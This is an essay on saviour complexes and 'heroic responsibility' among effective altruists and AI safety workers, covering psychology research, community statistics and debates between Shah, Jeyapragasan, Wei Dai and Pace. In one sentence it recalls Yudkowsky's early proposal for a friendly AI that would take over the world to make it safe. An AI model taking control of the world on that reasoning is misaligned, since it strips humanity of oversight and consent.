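# Saviour complex and perceived specialness in effective altruism and AI safety: effects on judgement and wellbeing

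## What a saviour complex is, and which communities are meant

A saviour complex is a self-image built on rescuing others, which a person keeps up even when the help fails or does harm. The term comes from everyday speech and popular psychology and is not a psychiatric diagnosis. Neither are "rescuer syndrome", "white knight syndrome" or "hero complex", which mean much the same. Two communities in particular invite the label. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money and time, and then to do it. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy workers, funders and campaigners who try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Someone in this state of mind might think, "AI could kill everyone I know. Hardly anybody is working on it. I happen to understand the problem, so if I take Saturday off and we lose, that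 is partly my doing."

Someone who thinks this might be vain, or ill with worry, or right. The label does not settle which.

Most descriptions of the saviour complex come from therapists and coaches writing about private life, and are based on their impressions from practice. *Escaping the Saviour Complex*, an article in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, distinguishes a willingness to help from a compulsive need to save. It describes a rescuer who sees problems where none exist, cannot say no, dislikes accepting help and draws self-worth from rescuing, while the other person never learns to cope alone. Philippe Jacquet's *The Saviour Complex*, an essay on a therapist's practice blog, gives a sharper test. Unlike a generous person, someone with a saviour complex cannot stop helping, because their self-worth depends on it.

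That test needs some adjusting before it fits a threat to the whole species, because humanity can't tell a rescuer to go away as a brother with a drinking problem can. The part about stopping still applies, and we can test it by offering the person a more able replacement and seeing whether she feels relieved or robbed.

On a milder view, the wish to save the world is nearly universal and mostly harmless. The psychologist Stephen Diamond, quoted in Hektoen International (2017), thinks everyone has a "messiah complex" somewhere and that it does good "when kept in check". On this view, the wish is a problem only when it takes control of a person.

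### Conditions that look similar

A grandiose delusion is a false belief in one's own exceptional power, identity or mission. Psychiatrists look for a belief that stays fixed whatever the evidence, and they normally exclude beliefs that the person's culture or subculture accepts. For example, a man who believes God has privately told him that he must defeat the Devil will not change his mind in response to evidence. A researcher who thinks AI may end humanity can usually name findings that would reassure her, and hundreds of her colleagues share the worry. But their agreement that the danger is real does not imply that they think she is the one who will avert it.

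Communal narcissism comes closer to what critics of EA tend to have in mind. Gebauer, Sedikides and colleagues (2012), in *Communal Narcissism*, proposed that some people feed the usual narcissistic motives (grandiosity, self-esteem, entitlement and power) by seeing themselves as exceptionally caring, where the familiar kind of narcissist claims to be exceptionally clever or commanding. They began by asking 342 people, most of them American internet volunteers, to list the grandiose thoughts they sometimes had about themselves. Of the 950 thoughts that the researchers could clearly classify, about a third concerned helpfulness, warmth or trustworthiness. From these they built the Communal Narcissism Inventory, 16 statements that people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). Some are domestic: "I am the most helpful person I know", "I am an amazing listener". Others could pass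 for a parody of an EA career plan:

- "I am going to bring peace and justice to the world."
- "In the future I will be well known for solving the world's problems."
- "I will be able to solve world poverty."
- "I will be famous for increasing people's well-being."

Peer ratings distinguish communal narcissism from real kindness. In the last of the five studies, about a hundred people in a German lecture hall rated themselves and one another. Those who scored high on the inventory saw themselves as warm and helpful, but their peers rated them low. A high score without that gap is harder to interpret, because the inventory measures how strongly someone agrees with a statement, not whether the statement is true. Among the undergraduates and internet volunteers who made up most of the samples, nearly everyone who expects to solve world poverty is mistaken, but a scientist in the final trial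 of a malaria vaccine could honestly agree with "I greatly enrich others' lives".

The remaining conditions involve fear more than grandeur. In clinical perfectionism, a person's self-worth depends on meeting harsh standards, usually in several parts of life. The test is whether a botched dinner or a clumsy email hurts in the same way as a failed project. If only failure in world-saving work hurts like this, clinical perfectionism is a poor fit, and the pattern looks more like impact obsession, in which self-worth depends on the good one has done.

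Scrupulosity, which clinicians usually treat as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder, is a tormenting fear of having done wrong, often with an inflated sense of responsibility. From outside, it can look just like a saviour complex. If the disaster happened, a scrupulous person would feel better when someone she trusted told her that none of it was her fault, at least until the doubt returned. The same reassurance wouldn't help a would-be saviour, because the rescue would still have failed.

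Impostor syndrome is a persistent fear of being less able than others think and of being found out. It differs from a saviour complex in how people respond to praise, which strengthens a saviour's self-image but frightens an impostor, who now has more to lose if found out. A person can still have both, believing "it all depends on me" and "I'm not good enough", and this is probably worse than having either alone.

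### Three claims inside the belief

The Saturday example combines three beliefs that a person can hold separately. The *stakes claim* is that the danger is enormous, the *scarcity claim* is that few people are working on it, and the *personal claim* is that the outcome depends on me. Only the personal claim is about the person who holds it, and it does not follow from the other two.

A person can fully accept the stakes claim and the scarcity claim without accepting the personal one. Suppose an engineer maintains the software that her organisation uses to test AI models for dangerous abilities. She works hard and goes home at six. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten, which is plenty for the stakes claim, and she knows that everyone in the field would fit in a mid-sized concert hall. She also knows that if she resigned, her employer would find a competent successor within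 a few months, so she sees no reason to hold the personal claim.

Engineers like her are not rare. Olvera (2026) writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that most of the people they know in AI safety are working on narrow, concrete problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity, the enforcement of export controls or the logging of AI failures. This is personal testimony, not a count, but Olvera has moved in these circles since 2017.

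An example with made-up numbers shows why people slide from the first two claims to the third. Suppose about 1,100 people working in AI safety will together lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. An equal share of that is roughly nine in a million. Multiplied by eight billion lives, the engineer's share is some 73,000 lives in expectation, which is an excellent reason to do the work. Yet the chance that the outcome depends on her is still only nine in a million, and lower once we account for whoever would replace her. "My work matters enormously" and "it depends on me" feel like the same thought, but in this example the second overstates her chance of deciding the outcome by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

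When the field had only a handful of people, saying that workers were scarce was closer to saying that each one was personally important. With five workers, the two claims are nearly the same, provided that the five can do anything at all. Each new recruit makes the claims less alike, which is why the size of the field matters here.

### Effective altruism

EA began around 2011, out of Oxford groups that encouraged people to give more and to give where it would help most. The philosopher William MacAskill was one of the founders. Its members look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable. Olvera describes the method as asking how many people something would help, whether anyone else is already working on it and whether it would happen without them. Asking about neglect trains people to notice scarcity. Members can also ask what would happen without them personally, which is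 the best available check on the personal claim.

The size of the effective altruism (EA) community depends on who counts as a member. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and online forum, tracks the users of its own programmes. In 2025 about 58,000 people took at least one step to learn more, and reading three pages of the website counted as a step. About 10,000 were involved more than once, and 4,900 had begun to act substantially on EA ideas, by a measure that relies heavily on attendance at selective conferences. About 2,700 held jobs that CEA regards as making a significant contribution. These figures leave out most people who only donate.

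The 2024 EA Survey drew 2,078 respondents. Their average age was 32, 69% were men and 75% were White. Among those who named a university, almost 30% had attended one ranked in the world's top 25. There is no list of everyone in the movement, so nobody knows how well the sample represents it, and less involved people are probably less likely to answer. The median respondent first got involved at 24, when many people are still choosing a career and a claim about where they are needed can decide their choice.

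### The rationalists

The rationalist community formed around the blog Overcoming Bias, which *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) dates to 2006 or 2007, and then around LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Rationalists want to reason better, and they have discussed risk from AI from the start. The community has no membership either. *2022 Survey Results*, a report on LessWrong's reader survey, lists 3,083 respondents for 2016, 61 for 2020 and 186 for 2022. These swings surely reflect who ran the survey and how widely they advertised it.

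The readership of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that many rationalists read, may be a better guide to the rationalist community. *ACX Survey Results 2025* records 5,975 respondents. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* treats the blog's readers as a reasonable approximation of the rationalist community, though plenty of people read a blog without joining a community. Respondents to the 2022 LessWrong survey were about 30 on average, a little younger than the EAs, and nearly half had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey.

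### The AI safety community

AI safety has the oldest institutions of the three. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, years before EA had a name. The field hardly grew for a long time, but it employed perhaps 400 people by 2022 and about 1,100 by 2025 (counted as full-time posts), with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. These totals come from adding up staff at known safety organisations, which misses academics who do safety research under another name and includes some people at broad institutes whose work has little to do with catastrophe. Looser estimates reach a few thousand. Far more people work on climate change by either count, so the scarcity claim is correct as a statement about numbers. Many newcomers enter through research fellowships and are early in their careers.

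Many people in the field believe the stakes claim, but few are certain of doom. In one survey of about 60 self-selected people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), the median respondent put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. About one in seven put it at 70% or more. Olvera likewise describes those who expect AI to wipe out humanity as a loud minority.

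Observers disagree about how far the three communities are really one. Rao, a critic who has had friends among the rationalists for nearly twenty years, groups them all under the name "EA formation". Olvera sees AI safety becoming a separate movement, with its own training programmes and recruits who care about AI but have no particular interest in EA. Both could be right, because communities can grow apart socially and still share funders. Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, pays for both malaria research and AI safety. Olvera's point matters more for questions of psychology, because a finding about EA members in 2019 may not hold for a security engineer who recently joined an AI safety organisation.

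### Three positions

Views on this fall roughly into three camps. One holds that the responsibility is real and that those who see the danger should take it up. Yudkowsky calls this attitude "heroic responsibility", which means treating an outcome as yours to secure whatever your job title. Another camp holds that people who feel singled out to prevent a catastrophe will judge evidence, colleagues and their own limits worse, even if the catastrophe is coming. The third attributes the problem to people's surroundings. It holds that when ambitious people in their twenties face a tiny job market, a few funders and a social circle that doubles as an employer, many of them will end up anxious and preoccupied with their own importance, whatever they think about AI.

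All three can accept that the danger is large and the workforce small. They disagree about whether the personal claim is ever true and, if so, of how many people; whether believing it improves or worsens someone's decisions; and where the distress comes from. Their explanations of the distress lead to different predictions. Suppose a young researcher constantly worries that the future depends on her, then gets a permanent, well-paid post without changing her beliefs. She should start to sleep better if the job market was causing her distress, but not if the belief was.

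## The case for taking responsibility for humanity's survival

Most people who hold this position would not think of themselves as having a saviour complex. They think that somebody has to make sure humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI, and that no institution has really taken this on. In their view, anyone who has noticed both facts has no good excuse for leaving it to someone else.

### Heroic responsibility

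The term comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a very long fan fiction that Yudkowsky published online between 2010 and 2015. In this version, Harry was raised by a professor and approaches magic as a scientist would. Many rationalists found the community through the story.

In chapter 75, Hermione has been fighting the school's bullies, and she tells Harry that the responsible thing would be to tell a teacher and let her take care of it. Harry disagrees. He holds that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault", and that neither following the school rules nor trying your best is an excuse. LessWrong's reference page *Heroic responsibility* reproduces the speech and defines the idea as the responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without shifting any of it on to others.

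Heroic responsibility means doing more than one's job. A nurse who spots a wrong dose on a chart and reports it to the doctor has done her job. Under heroic responsibility, she goes back an hour later to check whether the doctor changed the dose, and if he didn't, she finds someone who will, because she remains responsible until the patient is safe.

"Fault" is an odd word here, since the nurse did nothing wrong, and sympathetic readers tend to drop it. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes*, by the maker of an audio version of the novel, approvingly quotes a reader who took responsibility to mean what you are willing to do about a problem, whoever caused it. Read this way, heroic responsibility is a rule for action and makes no claim about who deserves credit. Suppose a car has stalled on a level crossing and it takes three people to push it off. The Shapley value, a standard method in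 game theory for dividing credit for joint work, gives each of them a third. Any one of them can still act as though the rescue were up to her, by running to fetch the other two and making sure they push, without thinking she is special.

Yudkowsky shows the strain this responsibility puts on Harry. In *Chapter 91* of HPMOR, after a troll has killed Hermione, Harry sits outside the room where her body lies and works out how a message sent back in time might have saved her. His father tells the eleven-year-old, "you aren't supposed to be protecting anyone!" Harry then gets the headmaster to remove both his parents from the school for their own safety, against his father's will. The maker of the podcast tried to live by Harry's rule while watching the nightly news, and writes that it came close to breaking them, though they also mention a genetic disposition to mental instability. They still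 consider the rule ideal, but call it "a moral code that only gods can uphold".

### From the danger to the duty

The world has more unsolved problems than anyone could take on, so the rule, read literally, seems to make all of them yours. The researcher Wei Dai has pressed this objection. Defenders reply that you choose your problem, and that heroic responsibility then covers every part of the one you chose. Their argument for choosing human survival goes roughly like this:

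1. An existential catastrophe would be worse than almost anything else that could happen, and the chance of one this century is not small.
2. Few people are working to prevent it.
3. Some people and projects do many times more good than the typical one, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which they will be.
4. Institutions often leave problems to nobody, even very large ones.
5. So an able person who sees all this should act as if the outcome were hers to secure.

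The stakes are the easiest part to defend, because the argument works even if it counts only people alive today. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, an equal share of the field's work saved some 73,000 living people in expectation. Many people who make the argument also count everyone who would never be born if humanity died out, which produces numbers so large that almost any reduction in the risk outweighs any other good deed.

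Each person adds more when few people work on a problem, because the first to arrive can pick the easiest and most valuable tasks. A common simplification is that progress grows with the logarithm of the number of workers, so a newcomer's contribution is inversely proportional to the number already there. On that assumption, the growth of AI safety from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 cut the value of a newcomer's contribution by almost two-thirds. A newcomer would still add roughly 900 times as much as she would by joining a million people on a problem of the same size and difficulty. Some advocates estimate that 300 to 1,000 people work on AI for each person working to make it safe.

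The third premise is that impact is heavy-tailed, which makes an average misleading. Suppose that 99 out of a hundred projects do one unit of good each and the other does a thousand. The average is about 11, so that is the expected impact for someone who starts a project with no idea how it will turn out, even though she has a 99% chance of doing just one unit of good. She has good reason to try for the outlier, since it accounts for most of the value, but no reason to think her project will be the one. The great majority of people who reason as she does will have ordinary careers. The harm that projects do may be just as lopsided.

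These three premises support choosing AI safety as a career and being ambitious in it, but the engineer from earlier who goes home at six could accept all of them without acting "as if the outcome were hers to secure". The case for acting that way depends on the fourth premise, which says that if everyone sticks to a well-chosen job, there will be gaps between the jobs, and a gap in this field could kill everyone. A field plausibly needs some people who look for such gaps. It is much less clear that everyone needs to, and some writers on AI strategy within this camp suspect that very few people can take on the whole problem. They would have the others take full responsibility for a piece of it.

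### The version for the office

Rationalists often explain the fourth premise with the example of a car dealership's owner. The dealership sells a car with a faulty part. Sales passes the complaint to legal, legal passes it to the garage, and the garage can't get the part and passes it back. After a week, nobody has called the customer. Everyone agrees that this is the owner's problem, because it's her money. If the dealership's advertising agency fails to run the ads, that is also her problem, however unfair, and she may have to chase the agency's own departments until the ads go out.

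So far this is ordinary management. It becomes heroic when a junior lawyer at the dealership, who has no stake in the business and won't get a bonus, sees that the complaint keeps being passed around without being resolved and decides to sort it out. Most workplaces depend on a few people who do this.

Experienced employees object that employers often don't want heroic responsibility. Managers like to control what they are formally in charge of. They may not understand the process an employee has rescued, so they neither notice the rescue nor reward it. An employee who asks who was supposed to do what will also sometimes find things that powerful colleagues want to keep quiet. This doesn't refute heroic responsibility, which was never meant as career advice. But the junior lawyer needs a fair idea of how the organisation works before she starts fixing it. The same applies in AI safety, where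 the people with the strongest sense of mission are often the newest.

### The call for more ambition

Some people in EA think the movement has become too timid. They accept that poverty, illiteracy and child deaths have fallen enormously over the past two centuries. But people now kill more than 70 billion farmed land animals a year, rich countries show no sign of eating less meat, and work on AI safety is not keeping up with what AI can do.

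Their deeper worry is that rulers and employers gave ordinary people rights partly because they needed their labour and feared their anger. If AI makes human labour less valuable, much of that pressure goes away, and this moral progress could reverse. If this is right, the default future is bad, and a few dozen more graduates of a training programme won't change it.

Supporters of taking responsibility for humanity's survival want EA to treat the course of society as its own job, since it is nobody else's. They think the movement has focused on making a fixed amount of altruism more effective and has hardly asked how to increase that amount. For example, it encourages members to give 10% of their income but seldom asks what would make someone want to give 90%. Supporters sometimes compare this attitude to that of wartime, when people accept duties to strangers that would seem fanatical in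 peacetime.

The advocates rule out violence and want hard constraints on what anyone may do for the sake of a good result. They accept that FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a leading EA donor and committed fraud, showed why such constraints are needed. But they believe EA overreacted and now worries too much about mistakes and too little about failing to act. They also think guilt is a poor motive and would rather people worked from generosity and enjoyment.

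This argument rests on the claim that people do more harm by failing to act than by overreaching. Failures to act get less attention, since journalists report on fraud but rarely on a billionaire who never paid for mosquito nets. The claim seems right for the world as a whole, because far more people do too little than too much.

The people who hear this advice are not typical of the world as a whole. One might be a 24-year-old who already works weekends on AI risk, and critics reply that heroic responsibility has a poor record among people like her. The disagreement is mainly about how well things would go if everyone carried on as they are, and how easily well-meaning people make things worse. Advocates expect things to go badly by default, and think people can avoid doing harm fairly easily if they stick to what ordinary morality would call good. The claim about avoiding harm is more convincing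 for malaria than for AI, where experts disagree about whether whole categories of well-intentioned work help or hurt.

### People who stepped in

Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov are the usual examples of individuals who may have helped prevent nuclear war. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that American missiles were approaching. Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Arkhipov was aboard a Soviet submarine that American ships were trying to force to the surface. According to a shipmate's later account, he talked the captain out of readying a nuclear torpedo.

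Neither man had set out to save the world. Each happened to hold a post that gave him a say, and each helped by refusing to escalate. Petrov later said he had been doing his job. These two cases show how much can depend on one person, which counts against the view that the personal claim is always false, but they don't show that a person should believe it about herself beforehand.

Oskar Schindler and Chiune Sugihara went further beyond their roles. Schindler, a member of the Nazi Party, came to occupied Kraków to make money, but spent his fortune on bribes to protect about 1,200 Jews. Sugihara, a Japanese consular official in Lithuania, wrote transit visas for Jewish refugees in 1940 after his ministry had refused permission. Both men were there by chance, but they chose to do something nobody expected of them, at considerable risk. They could also see the people they were helping and be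 confident that their actions would help.

E. D. Morel is closer to someone in AI safety. He was a clerk at a British shipping company when he noticed that its ships carried guns and manacles to the Congo and came back with rubber. He worked out that someone was taking the rubber by force and spent years campaigning against it. Like an AI safety researcher, he inferred a harm that most people couldn't see and gave up an ordinary career over it. But the harm he inferred, unlike a future AI catastrophe, had already happened, and witnesses could confirm it.

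These people seem to have shared the thought "I am here, and nobody else is going to do it". A researcher at an AI company who discovers that a colleague has faked a safety test can think the same and be right. Perhaps Yudkowsky could too in the early 2000s, when hardly anyone else worked on the problem. A student choosing between two fellowships, each with hundreds of applicants, would be mistaken to think it.

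The list also includes only people who turned out to be right. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, a short online essay, points out that Martin Luther King could have decided he was only one minister in one church, and Osama bin Laden could have decided that leading a global jihad wasn't his job, but both took heroic responsibility. The essay advises asking whether the goal is right before cheering on the person pursuing it.

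### Reasons to distrust the label

Defenders of this position can draw on some psychological research when others accuse them of a saviour complex. People often resent those who are visibly more moral than they are, a tendency psychologists call do-gooder derogation. Monin (2007) argued in a short review that such people threaten our view of ourselves, and that we can defuse the threat by suspecting their motives, trivialising what they do or rejecting them. Saying that someone "just has a saviour complex" is a way of suspecting their motives.

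The best-known evidence comes from *Do-Gooder Derogation*, in which Minson and Monin (2011) asked 47 meat-eating American students for three words that came to mind about vegetarians. Of these students, 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying". The students rated vegetarians as more moral than meat-eaters by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but they expected vegetarians to rate themselves as more moral by nine times that amount. The more superiority they expected, the more negative their words were (a correlation of −0.52). In a second study, 255 students rated vegetarians either before or after imagining how vegetarians would judge them. Those who imagined the judgement first gave slightly harsher ratings, by about a sixth of a point out of seven.

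Boileau, Grüning and Bless (2021), in *Too Good to be Liked?*, tested something closer to the saviour label. They gave 253 people, nearly all students in Germany, a made-up newspaper article about a student called Lisa. In one version she was pleasant and ordinary. In the other she helped disabled people and disadvantaged children, campaigned for the environment and was a loyal friend. Readers rated the second Lisa as more helpful and competent but liked her less. When they knew they would have to rate themselves next, they gave her 5.96 out of 9 for likeability, against 7.20 for the ordinary Lisa. Without that warning, the gap was too small to rule out chance.

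Readers also rated the helpful Lisa as more of a communal narcissist, by about two points out of nine. A second experiment, with 147 people, found the same difference even when Lisa's friends had put her forward and she wanted to stay anonymous, though the suspicion was stronger when she had sought publicity. So people can suspect someone of helping out of vanity simply because she helps a lot.

Resentment of do-gooders probably doesn't undermine the peer ratings that Gebauer and colleagues used to tell communal narcissists from kind people. Lisa's readers disliked her and still rated her as very helpful, which suggests that people can resent a do-gooder and still recognise that she helps others.

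Derogation also has limits. *When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?* reports that people only put down those who made sustainable choices for moral reasons when the choices threatened their own moral self-image. Uninvolved observers preferred the moral innovators to the self-interested ones. In *Virtue Discounting*, people thought good deeds less virtuous when others could see them, but still thought well of whoever did them. But resentment can be strong. According to the review *No good deed goes unpunished*, a persistent minority of players in laboratory games spend their own money to fine those who cooperate.

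None of these experiments involved AI safety or EA, and most of the participants were students reacting to strangers. They give an AI safety researcher a reason to discount the "saviour complex" label when it comes from someone who might see her work as a criticism of their own choices. That reason is much weaker when the label comes from a colleague who took the same pay cut and works on the same problem. A real saviour complex would also annoy people, so their annoyance isn't evidence that she is doing something right.

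## The case that the belief itself misleads

Many of the sharpest critics of heroic responsibility accept most of its premises. They think AI could end in catastrophe and that too few people are working to prevent it, and some are drawn to the idea themselves. In *Does Somebody Have To*, a speech for Secular Solstice, the rationalists' midwinter gathering, the speaker admires people who look at famine, plague and death and think "maybe I could fix that", but then argues with them, starting with the question in the title.

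### Trying to solve the whole problem

Kuhan Jeyapragasan argued for more ambition in a talk to organisers of university EA groups. The leading critical comment on the talk came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher (*All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*). Shah admits that he often slips into heroic responsibility himself, but he doesn't want to encourage it because he thinks its record is bad even without counting FTX.

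In his experience, people who feel this responsibility take on more than they can handle and get much less done. They leave useful jobs because they can't see how those jobs would solve everything, then move on to something worse. They cut corners because everything feels urgent, and some of what they skip turns out to matter. They undervalue conventional wisdom, and especially management, operations and maintenance, because it is hard to see how work like running payroll could save the world. They also talk themselves into long shots by reasoning that even a 1% chance of success would justify the attempt, when the real chance is more like 0.0001%.

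The engineer who maintains software for testing AI models could easily make the mistake of judging her job by whether it will secure humanity's survival. Her tests catch some dangerous abilities, but they don't make any model safe, and they do nothing about a company that skips them. She would stay if she asked only whether the job is useful. But if she expects it to secure humanity's survival, it will fall short, as would every other job she could get, and she may leave for whichever project makes the biggest promises.

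Shah argues that people can achieve less by taking on too much. In his example, if 100 people each solve 1% of a problem, they solve all of it. If each tries to solve the whole problem and manages 0.01%, together they solve only 1%. He expects that many of them would also make the problem worse.

All the loss in this example comes from the drop from 1% to 0.01% per person, and Shah gives no evidence for a drop that large. A smaller drop is easy to believe, because people who each want to take on the whole problem will start rival organisations, repeat each other's groundwork and neglect the dull parts. The example also assumes that half a solution is worth half as much as a whole one. That may be wrong for preventing a catastrophe, and if it is, the example gives a different answer.

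Suppose a problem has 100 necessary parts, each assigned to a different person with a 99% chance of finishing it. The chance that they finish everything is about 37% (0.99^100). Now add two people who have no part of their own but look for parts that others have dropped, and can each rescue one. The chance rises to about 92%. So Shah's division of labour can fail badly if nobody looks for gaps, but on these made-up numbers only two people in 102 need to do so.

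Or suppose that a single breakthrough would be enough. If each of the 100 has an independent 1% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, which is a good reason for all of them to try. If each has Shah's 0.0001% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in ten thousand. To decide whether to try, they need to know which case they are in, but nobody gets much practice at judging this because nearly every attempt fails in both cases.

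Shah accepts that someone with good enough judgement could take on heroic responsibility and avoid all these mistakes. But he thinks people's judgement is too poor for this, so they should lean towards the normal way of doing things.

### Jeyapragasan's reply

Jeyapragasan answered most of the list by arguing that people do more harm by failing to act than by overreaching. He accepted that some people cut corners out of urgency, but said that apathy, greed and laziness also produce bad work, and that he sees far more of those. Undervaluing convention can be harmful, he argued, but so can overvaluing it, as when well-off people never question how much they should donate or whether it is right to kill animals for food. He had also never heard of anyone who would take a job only if it solved everything.

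He thinks that people, including EAs, favour safe bets over long shots too much. For example, they donate to charities that GiveWell recommends on the strength of the evidence, when lobbying the US government to spend more on global health might do more good on average. He concedes that AI safety looks like a strong counterexample, but suspects that many people chose it because it is interesting and carries status in the community, rather than because they had carefully worked out that the gamble was worth taking.

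Only the reply about jobs contradicts Shah directly. It is weak evidence, because hardly anyone would give that as their reason for leaving. They would say instead that the work didn't feel impactful enough. The other replies are mostly about people in general.

Shah agreed that the world would be better if more people thought like EAs, and explained that his advice was only for EAs. Jeyapragasan called this a fair point and accepted that heroic responsibility can be risky for EAs who really put impact first, but his impression was that most self-described EAs don't put it first in their careers or donations. By the end, their main disagreement was about how many EAs put impact first.

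Jeyapragasan also gave up more of the original idea than his talk suggests. He wrote that he doesn't really identify with heroic responsibility, or with the thought that everything is his fault. He tries to do whatever helps most, even if it isn't his job, while cooperating with others and keeping to reasonable limits. The engineer could agree with all of this and still leave work at six.

Jeyapragasan and Shah still disagree strongly about whether well-meaning people can easily avoid doing harm. Jeyapragasan believes they can. In a separate discussion, Shah called it "pretty plausible" that a lot of political action, and of movement building for its own sake, has had a large negative impact. Leaving aside his worries about acting unilaterally, he was unsure whether he would shut it all down if he could. He felt the same about particular pieces of AI safety research, though definitely not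 about the field as a whole. If he is right that people can't easily tell which projects do harm, urging them to try harder will also lead to more harmful projects.

Other defenders reply that heroic responsibility never required anyone to do everything herself. The nurse who goes back to check a dose can still trust the pharmacist and the doctor wherever trust makes sense. But if the pharmacist makes a mistake, she doesn't use it as an excuse and tells herself that she trusted him too much. On this reading, she could take responsibility for the whole problem and still work on only 1% of it.

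This is a sensible way to live, but it is hard to find in the story that made the idea popular. Harry trusts hardly anyone to do a competent job, not even the very able teacher Hermione wanted to tell. A hospital also can't count on nurses like this, so it needs routines that keep patients safe even when nobody feels heroic.

### Boards, consent and the race between AI companies

While Shah worries mostly about people who accomplish less than they could, Wei Dai worries about those who accomplish a great deal. He thinks that heroic responsibility, or an equivalent idea that didn't come from Yudkowsky, is helping to drive the race between companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans. In his view, the companies are forcing this change on humanity without its consent or any political mandate, and their leaders think, or at least tell people, that trying to save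 the world justifies this. Heroic responsibility also seems to oblige Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, to resist if his board tries to dismiss him, as it did in 2023, and he believes it is obstructing his mission.

Wei Dai argues that because destroying things is easier than improving them, a few people with destructive values can ruin things for the rest if many people take heroic responsibility for whatever they value. He extends this to people with biased beliefs, who are much more common. Because individuals are bad at correcting their own biases, societies limit the damage with rules such as informed consent, company boards and the separation of powers. Someone who believes they must get the job done no matter what has a reason to ignore a board or a judge who stands in the way. A community that praises them for doing so can't easily criticise someone who does the same for a worse cause.

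This is an objection to spreading the idea, and it could be right even if heroic responsibility is good advice for some people. At least one EA who discussed Jeyapragasan's talk made a similar distinction. They valued the attitude highly for themselves but doubted that EA should promote it, and doubted even more that it would work for society as a whole.

Ben Pace, an administrator of LessWrong, replied that Wei Dai was confusing taking responsibility for the world with pursuing power. His sense is that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out to gain global power and influence. He suggested some signs of each motive. People who want responsibility turn down power, prestige and money that don't interest them, make sacrifices for ethical reasons, and stay with a problem long after others would have given up. People who want power change their cause when the fashion changes,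 take credit they haven't earned, and work with whoever has influence, however corrupt.

Pace also distinguishes broad power from narrow power. Someone with a billion dollars can use it for almost anything, so many people stand to gain by manipulating her, and the pressure warps her judgement. An engineer overseeing Soviet missile defences controls a few well-defined things, so there is less to gain from manipulating him. Pace thinks that people who care about one problem tend to end up with narrow power, since they have no use for other kinds. He cites James Watt, who struggled with poverty in his early years, improved the steam engine, and changed the world more than almost anyone in the government of his day.

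Pace and Wei Dai hardly disagree about the AI companies themselves. Pace thinks anyone could have predicted how so much money would affect people's thinking about AI. He adds that a founder who comes to believe her company is harmful can't simply shut it down. She can spend years trying to redirect it, or she can leave and be replaced. So he considers it irresponsible by default to build such a company, even for a founder who is sure she will stay sane.

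Wei Dai asked how anyone could tell the two motives apart, and whether the difference would matter if power corrupts most people whatever they intended. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky himself first proposed building a friendly AI that would take over the world and make it safe. If Yudkowsky and others misapplied a sound idea, somebody needs to work out what went wrong and how to stop it happening again. Wei Dai guesses that warnings won't help much, because evolution has given people a deep drive for status and power. He would rather not spread ideas or build AI that people will predictably misuse.

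Pace answered that building AI was not an obvious route to power when Yudkowsky took it up, since nobody yet expected it to bring billions of dollars or much prestige. He also denied that power corrupts most people, citing Watt, Petrov and the philosopher Francis Bacon. Bacon is a poor example, because he confessed to taking bribes as Lord Chancellor of England and lost the post in 1621. His lasting influence came from his books, though, which fits Pace's point about the two kinds of power. Pace allowed that he might not have addressed the worry about predictable misuse. He did not address it, because most of his signs take years to show, and an ambitious founder may already have the company by then.

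Another reader of Wei Dai's argument doubted that boards and similar safeguards make much difference for AI, and suggested adding a rule to heroic responsibility against doing anything that some notable group would consider very harmful overall. The rule is meant to counter the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of several well-meaning people can take a risky step alone, so the most optimistic of them ends up deciding for everyone. Wei Dai replied that nobody has tested this rule, whereas boards and courts already exist, and that it is reckless to weaken them before something better is ready.

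Another objected that Wei Dai had misread the idea. Yudkowsky has written at length that moral rules hold even when the stakes are enormous, so heroic responsibility obliges you to win without breaking them and without fooling yourself. Founders in every industry also fight boards that try to remove them, without needing a theory of heroism. This is a good defence of what Yudkowsky meant, but a weaker answer to Wei Dai, who is worried about people who do fool themselves and who will mostly remember the line about rules being no excuse.

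The point about ordinary founders weakens the claim about the race. Companies race to develop drugs and phones without believing that they are saving humanity, and the money in AI would probably have started a race with or without a mission. Wei Dai's argument is stronger if the mission mainly affects recruitment, by making jobs at AI companies more appealing to researchers who think the technology is dangerous and would otherwise stay away.

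### Villains take responsibility too

*Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* gives the example of a James Bond villain who decides that he personally will overthrow the world order. He has taken heroic responsibility, because he sets an audacious goal, ignores social disapproval and doesn't wait for anyone's permission. Housing politics offers more realistic examples. Campaigners for more building have taken heroic responsibility for bringing down house prices, and a neighbour who will do whatever it takes to block the new flats has taken heroic responsibility too. They can't both be improving the city, and some of their effort cancels out.

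The same can happen in AI safety. One researcher founds a company because she thinks careful people must build powerful AI first. Her former colleague campaigns to shut the company down because he thinks it is speeding up the race. Each means well, is unusually driven and believes that the outcome depends on them, but at least one is making things worse.

One reader of the essay replied that heroic responsibility is still a sign of moral strength. On this view, people deserve some blame if they don't act on their beliefs, and also if they act on them without carefully checking them. If we judge people on both counts, heroic responsibility deserves credit only when it comes with a lot of checking.

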